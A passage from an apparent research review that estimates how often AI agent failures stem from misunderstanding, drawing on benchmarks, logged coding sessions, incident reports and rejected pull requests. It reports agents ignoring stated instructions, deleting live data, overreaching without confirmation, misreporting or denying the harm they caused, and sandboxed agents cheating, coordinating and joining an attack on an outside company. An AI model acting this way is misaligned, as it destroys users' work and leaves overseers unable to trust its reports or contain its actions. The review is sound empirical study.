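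HORIZON has a similar problem with assumptions, which its categories make worse. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. One category, "instruction", combines ill-defined instructions with instructions that the agent only partly understood. Its examples include a request to "show churned users" that never defines churn, which is a specification gap, and a robot that puts a block in the matching bowl when told to use the *mismatching* one, which is a misreading.

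The bowl also appears in the example of "false assumption", where the robot assumes that the task is the more familiar matching version and places a red block in a red bowl. The behaviour is the same in both examples, so an annotator who saw only the trace would struggle to choose between the labels.

Wang and colleagues classify 72.5% of failures as "process-level" and 27.5% as "design-level". Process-level failures include instruction failures, while design-level failures include false assumptions and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent stops applying a constraint that the user stated earlier. Because both groups include misunderstandings, neither percentage measures how often agents misunderstand the task.

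### Requirements that change during the run

In the tasks described so far, the request stays the same from start to finish. In 149 of LiveGeo's tasks, something changes while the agent is working, such as a restaurant closing or a road becoming impassable. Of the 309 changes that Zhou and colleagues wrote into these tasks, 188 updated what the user or another participant required. The agent has to open an app, usually the messaging app, to find out about these updates.

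The nine models' average success rate fell from 19.1% on the unchanging versions of the same tasks to 5.7% when the changes occurred. Zhou and colleagues attribute 79.4% of the failures under changing conditions to "change monitoring failure", in which the agent never learns of an update it could have looked up. For example, an agent that has not opened the user's new message is pursuing a goal the user no longer has. Whether this counts as misunderstanding depends on the same question as it does for the constraints that agents never perceived in ANCHOR.

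If agents missed every kind of update at the same rate, about three-fifths of the missed updates would be instructions, and these would account for roughly 48% of the failures. This is a very rough figure, since a task can have as many as twelve changes and missing just one can make it fail. Still, it shows how large the share of failures from misunderstanding could become if we counted an unread instruction as a misunderstanding.

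Zhou and colleagues also gave the updates directly to three of the models. These models succeeded on 21.9% of tasks when nothing changed, 16.3% when they received every relevant update, and 7.2% when they had to discover the updates themselves. Most of the drop therefore came from failing to discover the updates, but some of it remained even when the models had them all.

Among the runs in which the agent saw every relevant change, 36.4% reported the changes correctly and still reached the wrong decision. These failures may not all be execution errors, because a correct report in LiveGeo means copying the full text of each message word for word. An agent can do that without understanding what the message implies for its plan.

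### The shares that the studies allow

The contrast between ElderBench and OfficePrism fits the idea that task wording largely determines the result, but it is limited evidence because the two studies examined different agents on different tasks, and only one had a label for misreadings. The gap in misread goals between τ-bench and Flash is stronger evidence because Barke and colleagues labelled both with the same categories, though these settings also differ in more than their wording.

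These figures depend on the scaffold as well as the wording. In the coding runs, 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures counted as epistemic in one scaffold and 80% in another, on the same set of tasks.

Classifications of agent failures often have no separate class for misread goals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures reported in 27 papers on agents into six clusters, including tool errors, planning failures and poor coordination between agents. None is specifically for misread goals, and the two closest cover planning and constraint satisfaction, and safety failures under "adversarial or underspecified conditions".

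The table gives the narrow and broad shares as far as the published figures allow. Where a published category combines misreadings with something else, the figure is a limit and depends on the labels being correct.

| Study | Task wording | Failures | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues (ElderBench) | Older adults' own words, in one message | 63 | At most 57.1% | Not derivable |
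| Liu and colleagues (OfficePrism) | Model-written tickets, tested and curated | 101 | Not derivable | Not derivable |
| Zhao and colleagues (Terminal-Bench runs) | Human-curated instructions with a test program | 1,184 | At most 30.7% | 14.9% to 45.6% |
| Wang and colleagues (HORIZON) | Existing tasks, checked as solvable and then lengthened | Part of 3,100+ runs | Not derivable | Not derivable |
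| Zhou and colleagues (LiveGeo, unchanging tasks) | Model-written from a list of constraints, then reviewed | About four in five attempts at 1,088 tasks | At most 20.4% | Not derivable |

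## What logged sessions with real users show

Benchmarks use a test program or an expected answer to determine whether the agent failed. Real users rarely have an answer to compare with, so the best evidence is often their next message. A developer usually moves on to the next request if the agent did the right thing, and may complain if it didn't.

Tang and colleagues used these complaints to find failures in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They counted each breakdown that drew a correction or an objection as an episode. A session can contain several episodes, even if the agent eventually got the job done.

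### From chat logs to labelled episodes

The sessions come from two tools that record developers' conversations with coding agents. Developers saved 14,789 of them with SpecStory and published them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The other 5,785 come from the dataset introduced in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects sessions from developers who opted in to public logging. All the sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

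A language model, GPT-5.4, analyzed the sessions in three steps. It first read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For every breakdown, it recorded what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer responded and what problems resulted, with quotations from the log. It had to leave out any odd behavior by the agent that the developer did not object to.

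In the second step, the same model checked whether the quotations in each record supported its claim. It kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records, or 53.9%, and rejected the rest, mainly because they relied on things the log did not show or on complaints that no developer had made. Two people then reviewed 200 of the records it kept and judged 93% of them genuine.

In the third step, the model gave each remaining episode a symptom label for what the agent did wrong and a cause label for why. For the developer who asked for pagination and got endless scrolling, the symptom was a misread intention and the cause was a gap in the request.

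The results do not seem to depend much on the choice of model. Tang and colleagues repeated all three steps on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and a similar mix of symptoms.

### Symptoms and causes

The table gives the share of episodes with each symptom, for all sessions and separately for editor and command-line sessions. Editor sessions take place inside a program for writing code, such as Cursor. Command-line sessions run in a text terminal, as Claude Code's usually do. The last column matches each symptom to the nearest of the five categories.

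| Symptom | All | Editor | Command line | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken developer constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Broken constraint, with some misread goals |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Misread goal or specification gap |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | None |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | Execution error |
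| Wrong project diagnosis | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Execution error |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Depends on why the agent did more than asked |
| Operational error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | Execution error |

Inaccurate self-reporting has no counterpart among the five because it usually adds to another failure. In one episode, an agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer's next message was a database error about a missing column. The missing column was the original failure, and the false report made things worse.

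The shares in the "All" column add up to about 130%, or slightly more with the few episodes labelled "other", because some episodes have more than one symptom label. Almost 70% have one label and nearly all the rest have two. For example, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the slides. This episode is labelled both overreach and misread intent, so adding the two shares would count it twice.

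An episode can have more than one label, so the 38.33% for broken constraints and the 26.95% for misread intent can't simply be added. At least 10% of all episodes have some other combination of labels, so at most about 20% can have both of these. The share with at least one of the two is therefore between about 45% and 65%.

The causes overlap much less, since 94% of episodes have only one.

| Cause | All | Editor | Command line |
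|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clearly received instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Acting before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default habits overriding a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

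The most common cause is a catch-all category. All the percentages are also less exact than they look, because two human annotators working independently chose the same cause only 65% of the time.

The episodes with no determined cause were mostly execution failures. The log did not show what caused about half of the faulty implementations, probably because it did not include the project files that would explain them. Excluding the undetermined episodes from the total would raise the share due to unfollowed instructions from 36% to 50%, largely by removing episodes in which the agent wrote bad code or misreported its progress.

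### Broken constraints against misread goals

Agents broke constraints in about 6,200 episodes and misread the user's intent in about 4,300. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request, and these count as specification gaps under the five categories. Excluding those episodes lowers misread intent from 27% of episodes to about 15%, less than half the share of broken constraints.

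Using the labels as they stand, the narrow share is at most 15%. Adding broken constraints gives the broad share, 38% to 53%. Adding specification gaps as well gives the widest share, 45% to 69%. The ranges are wide because the labels overlap.

However, part of the imbalance comes from how the labels are defined. Under the labelling model's instructions, "misread developer intent" applies only to requests that left room for interpretation, while "developer constraint violation" covers any instruction the developer stated literally, including one about what to do. An agent that received a clear request and did something else therefore counts as breaking a constraint, even if it misread the goal.

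In one session that Baumann and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. This looks like a misread goal, but under the labelling instructions it would probably count as a constraint violation. The narrow share could therefore exceed 15%, and the published labels do not show by how much.

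The constraint label also seems to cover failures that belong elsewhere. In Tang and colleagues' example, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed the existing user accounts, then proposed further changes that would have deleted them again. The record describes a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible, but the label's definition requires a literal instruction. The agent may have failed to foresee what its changes would do, which would make this an execution error.

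Counting episodes doesn't show how serious each one was. Most only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust, but 1,372 damaged code or systems. A quarter of the faulty implementations caused such damage, so faulty code was involved in about half of the damaging episodes, compared with 18% of all episodes. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

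### Editors, command lines and the trend to April 2026

Agents broke constraints more often per message in editor sessions than in command-line sessions, even though broken constraints make up a smaller share of editor episodes (32.26%, against 49.49% on the command line). Editor sessions had about 13 episodes per 100 user messages and command-line sessions about 5. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line.

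Faulty code accounts for most of the difference in shares between editor and command-line sessions. Editor sessions have about 3 episodes of it per 100 messages, compared with 0.4 on the command line, so broken constraints dominate command-line sessions partly because users there rarely complain about code.

The two kinds of use still differ in their agents and tasks. Command-line users may also hand over more work per message, and so have fewer occasions to complain. When Tang and colleagues compared the two settings within the SpecStory data alone, the differences in share were smaller but in the same direction. Broken constraints made up 44.75% of command-line episodes in that data, and faulty code 11.65%.

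Developers complained less often over time, with the fitted rate falling by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages between February 2025 and April 2026. Command-line sessions, which have a lower rate, became more common, but even a complete switch from editors to the command line would explain only about 8 of those 12 if the rate within each setting had stayed the same. Better agents probably account for some of the rest, though developers may also have changed what they ask for or how readily they complain.

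The mix shifted from faulty code towards constraint violations in both settings, although the decline in faulty code on the command line was too small to be statistically significant. Misread intent showed no significant trend in either setting.

Constraint violations make up a growing share of episodes, but agents may not be breaking constraints more often. If the number of episodes per message halved while the share involving constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, developers would complain about broken constraints a quarter less often. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at following instructions.

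Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is loosely consistent with the decline in faulty code. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it covers, the share devoted to fixing something broken fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. But that share includes bugs that people had written themselves, and users were also turning to other kinds of work, such as data analysis and writing documents.

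### The failures nobody mentioned

The study by Tang and colleagues includes only episodes in which a developer visibly complained, so it misses failures that developers dealt with silently. The researchers acknowledge this and expect to miss some kinds of failure more than others. A developer who spots a small coding mistake in an editor can often fix it faster than describe it. An agent that ignores a rule is likely to do so again, which gives the developer more reason to complain. The method therefore probably overstates how common broken constraints are and understates how common faulty code is.

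The logs contain about 2.15 broken-constraint episodes for every faulty-code episode, but developers may fix some coding mistakes without complaining. If they complained about every broken constraint but silently fixed 54% of coding mistakes, the two kinds of failure would actually be equally common. If they silently fixed two thirds of coding mistakes, faulty code would account for 39% of all failures and broken constraints for 28%.

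Developers plausibly correct many agent mistakes without complaining about them. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote with the code that developers saved to their projects. In sessions where the agent contributed to the saved code, developers had deleted nearly 30% of the lines it produced. Some of those deletions may have followed a complaint, and the comparison does not show whether a deleted line was badly written or part of the wrong feature.

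*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined a sample of rejected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and found that 67.9% had no clear feedback explaining the decision.

To estimate how often people stay silent when a chatbot fails them, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations that contained a failure, 79% showed no overt sign that the user had noticed. That figure is a poor guide to coding sessions, because 63% of the conversations in the sample had only one user message, so the user never wrote a later message that could include a complaint. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%.

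Even 50% may be too high for coding. Among the ten most common chatbot uses, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, perhaps because programmers can run the code and see that it fails. These chatbots were also two years older than most of the agents in the logs. Still, 50% is close to the 54% at which the ranking would change, so faulty code might actually rank above broken constraints.

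Potts and Sudhof found that one of the most frequent failures is the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot answers a different request from the one the user had in mind, but plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it. This failure was most strongly associated with creative writing, where users can't run a test to check the output.

The SWE-chat logs also leave out some sessions, which probably hides misread goals more than coding mistakes. The tool never publishes a session if the developer abandons the agent's output entirely, and a developer has good reason to do that when the agent built the wrong thing from the start. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that a language model had rated least successful, and the most common problems were interruptions that ended the session early and work unrelated to the request. Many more sessions like these may be missing from the dataset.

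The omissions therefore bias the share of misunderstandings in both directions, but the effect that Tang and colleagues describe is probably larger. Developers tend to decide what the agent should do and leave the details to it. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. They are more likely to notice a departure from a plan they made than a flaw in code they did not write. The true share of misunderstandings is probably lower than the share among complaints, mainly because the logs miss some execution errors.

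### Other counts of pushback

Baumann and colleagues also counted pushback directly. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. Tang and colleagues, whose data include an earlier release of the same dataset, found only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions.

The two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately, so five messages about one bug count as five instances of pushback. Tang and colleagues would usually record those messages as one episode, and only if the quotations supported it. The labelling model in SWE-chat was also instructed to lean towards pushback when a message contained words such as "undo" or "you missed".

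The higher figure cannot be divided into misunderstandings and poor work, because its "correction" label covers users who supply missing context, correct a misunderstanding, point out a factual error or change their minds halfway through. A developer who writes "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushing back, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The small model that applied the labels matched human labels only 67% of the time.

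Pushback in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable between January and September 2026, while episodes in the other study declined up to April. The trends may differ because the studies cover different periods, or because developers kept steering their agents just as much while the agents made fewer serious mistakes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives common reasons for interrupting Claude Code, based on 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself sorted into groups:

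| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change requirements during the task | 5% |

The listed groups cover 68% of interruptions. At least 14% of interruptions were not failures, because the user had enough help or preferred to take over. In 5%, the user changed the requirements, and the agent could not have known about the new goal.

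The largest group, in which users provide "missing technical context or corrections", mixes several of the five categories. It would include both a user who forgot to say which database to use and a user who sees the agent editing the wrong file. The first case is a specification gap, while the second could be a misread goal or an execution error, depending on why the agent opened that file. The group's size therefore puts no useful limit on the share of misunderstandings.

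Interruptions also depend on the user's habits. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each action, and step in when they see a problem. They may also attempt harder tasks. Interruptions could therefore rise as a team gains experience, even if its agents made no more mistakes.

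## What vendors' incident accounts and user complaints show

Developers in logged sessions usually complain in a line or two, but when an agent destroys something valuable, the user may publish a full account, the vendor may reply, and reporters may compare the two. Such accounts can explain a single failure better than a dataset label can, but they can't show how common that kind of failure is, because hardly anyone publishes an account of a small mistake that was easily reversed, such as a change to the wrong button.

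Public records are heavily skewed towards harmful incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 public records of events involving agents. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those (95%) did real harm. By contrast, about 9% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in logged sessions damaged code or systems.

### Two explanations of one deletion

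In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. The agent deleted his live database even though, according to the AI Incident Database, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told it not to make changes.

Lemkin blamed disobedience, asking in a post that The Stack reprinted how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admits disregarding an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

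Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable but gave a different account, in which an agent working "in development" had deleted data from the production (live) database. Tom's Hardware reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones over the weekend. Fortune (2025) also reports a planning-only mode, which lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

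Lemkin's and Masad's explanations can both be true, but they put the deletion in different categories. Lemkin's makes it a broken constraint. Masad's allows that the agent may have believed it was working on a development copy, and a mistake about the system is an execution error. Broken constraint is still the better label, because an instruction to show every change first applies whichever database the agent thought it was using.

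As with the shop's telephone customers, that label doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood, perhaps by thinking the freeze covered code but not data. Masad promised a postmortem to determine what happened, according to NDTV.

The two sides' accounts differ even more in a second case. Press reports blamed a 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on a coding agent called Kiro, which had supposedly decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied that an AI bot had taken down AWS. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite both versions in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They tried to rebuild the incident offline but couldn't reproduce the deletion in a cloud setting, and note that such reports describe the harmful command but little of the session before it.

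If the press is right, the agent probably chose a drastic way to do what it was asked, which would be an execution error. If Amazon is right, much of the fault lies in the permissions, which the five categories don't cover. The public record doesn't show which account is right, so this failure is undetermined.

Users and vendors both have a stake in such disputes. Users who say the agent disobeyed can avoid explaining why it had access to a live database, and blaming the access settings spares vendors from explaining what their agent did with that access.

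### What the agent took the request to be

In another case from July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, deleted a user's files after "misinterpreting" a sequence of commands, according to the title of *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database. The details show, however, that the agent had not misunderstood the task.

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent did not notice, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This is an execution error, because the agent understood the request throughout but misread the result of a command.

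Other well-known losses have the same shape. In one complaint, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, reorganised some documents by copying them and deleting the originals. Apple's iCloud service had moved the contents online and left empty placeholders on the computer, so the agent copied the placeholders. In another case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde set out to tip a stranger on the social network X and sent a fortune in cryptocurrency, apparently because it had the token amount in the wrong unit. (One headline valued the gift at $250,000 and another at $442,000.)

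The clearest case of a forgotten instruction involves OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told her assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe how it compacted its context, replacing the long conversation with a shorter version. The instruction was lost, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. Although to the user this looks the same as defiance, it is a broken constraint, close to what Reason calls a lapse.

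*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live system, with the rule "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file, and the system would not start. The developer and the researchers both treat this as a plain violation of the rule, and they are probably right. But new code often needs new settings, and an agent might assume "code" doesn't include configuration files, in which case it misunderstood the rule.

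The same agent also added a library without checking that it would run on the developer's hosting service. This crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback. The crash was an execution error, so classifying the whole complaint as a broken constraint would leave it out of the count.

Al Hasan and Biswas also describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been reasonable. The researchers blame the agent's lack of cost awareness. If the request set no budget, it had a specification gap. However, the word "development" strongly hinted that a less expensive setup would do, and the agent never checked the size of the data. Duplicating existing services was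 an execution error regardless of budget.

The largest incident of 2026 is hard to classify as either a misunderstanding or poor execution. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found from the agents' messages and transcripts that agents with an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat through an internal OpenAI service, where they noticed agents in other sandboxes. One agent set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

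Agents that look for a way to cheat presumably understand what an honest solution would be, so it is hard to say they misread the goal. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention no rule against messaging other agents. If there was none, the first step reflects a specification gap, though that term seems too mild for the lack of a rule against attacking another company. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a similar mixture in British government tests, where some prompts were misconfigured but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

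### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Many of these accounts include an explanation by the agent. Lemkin's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score the disaster, gave it 95 out of 100. It also told him he could not restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.

Gupta's agent did somewhat better. In its apology, which Gupta published as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, it correctly guessed that the command to create the folder had failed. But it also said it had sent the files to "an unknown location", when it had overwritten nearly all of them.

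When an agent explains its actions afterwards, it writes new text to fit the conversation, and by then the user is usually angry. It can consult the record of what it did, as anyone else can, but there is little reason to think it has reliable access to whatever produced those actions. The user's question can also shape the explanation, since asking why the agent ignored an order suggests that it did ignore it.

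Agents can also understate the harm they cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran current models on rebuilt versions of reported incidents and checked for harm with code rather than relying on the agents' statements. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers also had a model read 164 harmful sessions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen output that revealed the danger, but in none of those 64 did it name the danger before acting. When an agent later confesses to ignoring a risk, its earlier text may well never have mentioned that risk.

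Users nevertheless offer models' confessions as proof. In *To the Google Gemini Safety & Alignment Team*, a post on Google's developer forum, user3836 complained that a model had stopped system services without permission. The user cited the model's own "Incident Report", in which it compared itself to a bull in a china shop, but this adds little evidence beyond the log. The user also asked Google to forbid such actions, which suggests that the original request had not mentioned them. Another complaint was that the agent had frozen a session for 50 minutes by using a command that waits for typed input, an execution error that can be identified without a confession.

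Some complaints can't be resolved without logs. *Gemini CLI Bug Report* accuses the agent of deleting the folders of competing AI products and calls this either a catastrophic bug or "the most suspicious coincidence in AI history". Someone replied that developers would need the logs to tell a bug from an unintended command.

### What incident collections leave out

The mix of causes in a collection of incidents depends largely on its rule for what to include, even though a collection looks more like data than a single story does.

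METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it deceived. An agent that honestly misread a request does not qualify. The list is reasonable for studying deliberate misbehaviour, but the share of misreadings in it should be close to zero however often agents misread requests.

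Wang, Alam and colleagues gathered a broader set of 253 reported incidents and checked each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, usually for a wrong number, date or model name, and found two more that the sources contradicted. For example, one headline attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

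In 72 of the incidents they studied, an agent's action did harm outside tests and demonstrations. The main causes were as follows.

| Cause | Incidents | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database, path or amount | 23 | Mostly execution error |
| Unchecked authority, such as a drastic step without confirmation | 21 | Execution error or specification gap |
| Goal overreach, such as leaving the assigned scope | 10 | Depends on what the agent had been told |
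| Disregard of an explicit instruction | 7 | Broken constraint |

Misunderstanding accounts for 10% of these incidents if only broken constraints (the last row) count, and 24% if overreach counts too. Neither figure covers misunderstanding in the broad sense, because the scheme has no label for a misread goal. Labellers also chose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which hides gaps in the request. Deleting the wrong database, for example, counts as "wrong target" even if the request was unclear. Agreement was only fair. A second model labelled the same 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same cause for 55.

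The table's second row covers only incidents in which the agent did roughly what it was asked, so at least 29% of the incidents in the table don't seem to involve a misunderstanding.

The size of a collection depends on who publishes incidents. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, one security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Excluding that site raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The researchers warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. Vendors that disclose more look worse, and people rarely report safeguards that worked.

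Wang, Alam and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This increase does not show that the average agent became more dangerous, because people gave agents far more work in 2026 and reporters had learned to look for such stories.

### Issues filed against coding tools

Users of coding tools can also file issues, which are public reports on a tool's project page. These reports include many less dramatic failures, but two studies that used Claude Code's issues reached very different conclusions.

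Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues and confirmed 547 safety failures. Constraint violations were among the dominant risks, along with destructive operations, authorisation bypasses and deception. But the researchers had removed ordinary bugs that did no operational damage, so the sample would include an agent that broke a rule and took down a server but was unlikely to include code that simply didn't work. They also note that issues often leave out the exact prompt.

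Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and traced 37.3% of them to errors in configuration, integration or the interfaces between programs. Their definition of a bug generally excludes a model that misunderstands an instruction, unless it does so consistently, and they add that users rarely report such cases. Reports may be rare even if misunderstandings are not, because someone whose agent misread a request will normally rephrase it, while someone whose terminal has crashed needs the vendor to fix it.

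### Rejected code changes

Rejected pull requests avoid some of this bias, because researchers can draw a random sample from all of them. At least five studies have done so using AIDev, a dataset of changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects between January and July 2025, so the agents studied are more than a year old.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected changes, of which 562 were still available. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) looked only at bug fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) left out changes with no human comments. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* also sampled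 changes written by people, but the table omits those changes.

| Study | Rejected changes | No visible reason | Defective | Unwanted or off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% | 24% | 7% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | 13% | 1% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 9% | 39% | No separate category |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | 36% | No separate category |
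| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 545 | 69% | 1% | 2% |

Most of the remaining rejections had little to do with the quality of the agent's work. For instance, someone else had already fixed the problem, or the project automatically closed the change after inactivity. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 rejected changes and likewise found that the most common reasons were that the project had moved on or the change was too complex. Only 4.4% were rejected for a problematic approach or poor code.

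The share of rejected pull requests with no visible reason ranges from 9% to 69% in samples from a single dataset. Much of this difference probably comes from what each team accepted as a reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* relied on the review discussion and found no explanation in 83% of cases for OpenAI's Codex. Alam and colleagues attributed 55% of Codex's rejected fixes to failing tests, which can lead to a rejection that nobody comments on.

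Only Ehsani and colleagues found enough off-target changes to compare with defective ones. Of their 40 off-target changes, 24 were unwanted features, 7 had descriptions that showed a misunderstanding of the task, and 9 came from the agent misunderstanding or failing to follow a reviewer's instructions. Another 133 changes were defective, so off-target changes make up 23% of the 173 rejections they traced to the change itself.

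That percentage could be too high or too low. The examples of "unwanted features" include a change that newer work had replaced and one that was too big to review. Neither involves a misunderstanding, and leaving out the whole class lowers the figure to 11%. But the class of incorrect implementations, with 19 cases, explicitly includes changes that solve the wrong problem. Counting all 19 cases as misunderstandings, along with the unwanted features, raises the figure to 34%. Some of the 99 failures in automated checks may also have started with a misread request, since code that does the wrong thing often fails its tests.

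Abujadallah and colleagues found only 2 fixes out of 306 that rested on an incorrect understanding of the requirements, against 41 that were wrong, incomplete or broke something. They chose bug fixes partly because such tasks are narrow, and narrow tasks leave less to misread. Alam and colleagues have no class for misreadings. The nearest is "fix rejected by maintainers", which has 16 cases in their main count but 30 in total across their breakdown by agent.

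Rejections also reflect what the maintainer wants, and the maintainer is often not the developer who asked an agent to build the feature. An agent can therefore do exactly what its user wanted and still produce something that the project doesn't want. This happens to human contributors too. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, 2.8% of rejected human changes (three cases) were turned down because they did not serve the project's interests, compared with 0.7% of rejected agent changes (four cases). With so few cases, the difference may mean nothing, but the human contributors presumably knew what they were trying to build.

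## Finding the error that decided the run

A maintainer who rejects a pull request often gives one reason, but a trace usually contains several errors and no stated reason for the failure. In the 44 Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues read, the annotators marked 295 failures, or 6.7 per run. To count each run once in the share of misunderstandings, someone has to choose which error to classify it by.

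### Three decisive errors in one run

Suppose the shop owner again asks an agent to remove inactive customers from the mailing list but keep anyone who bought this year. This time the agent takes eight steps.

1. It opens the customer table and finds the inactive customers.
2. It deletes ten of them as a trial, without looking at their orders. Three of the ten bought something this year.
3. It realises that it should have checked the orders first and restores all ten. The restore switches off their newsletter, which the agent does not notice.
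4. It fetches this year's orders, receives the first hundred and takes them for the complete set.
5. It lists the inactive customers who do not appear in those hundred orders. The three from the trial are not on the list, but other recent buyers are.
6. It deletes everyone on the list.
7. It runs a check that prints every buyer from this year who will not get the newsletter, and takes the output for a list of buyers who will.
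8. It reports that everything went well.

Researchers use at least four rules to decide which of these errors to count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. Barke and colleagues choose the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent never recovers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who published Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs, look for the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. MAST counts every error.

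| Rule | Error counted | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest fault that reaches the failure (Wang and colleagues) | Step 2 | Broken constraint |
| Earliest failure never recovered from (AgentRx) | Step 4 | Execution error |
| Earliest error whose correction would have saved the run (Who&When) | Step 7 | Execution error |
| Every error (MAST) | Steps 2, 4, 7 and 8 | One broken constraint, three execution errors |

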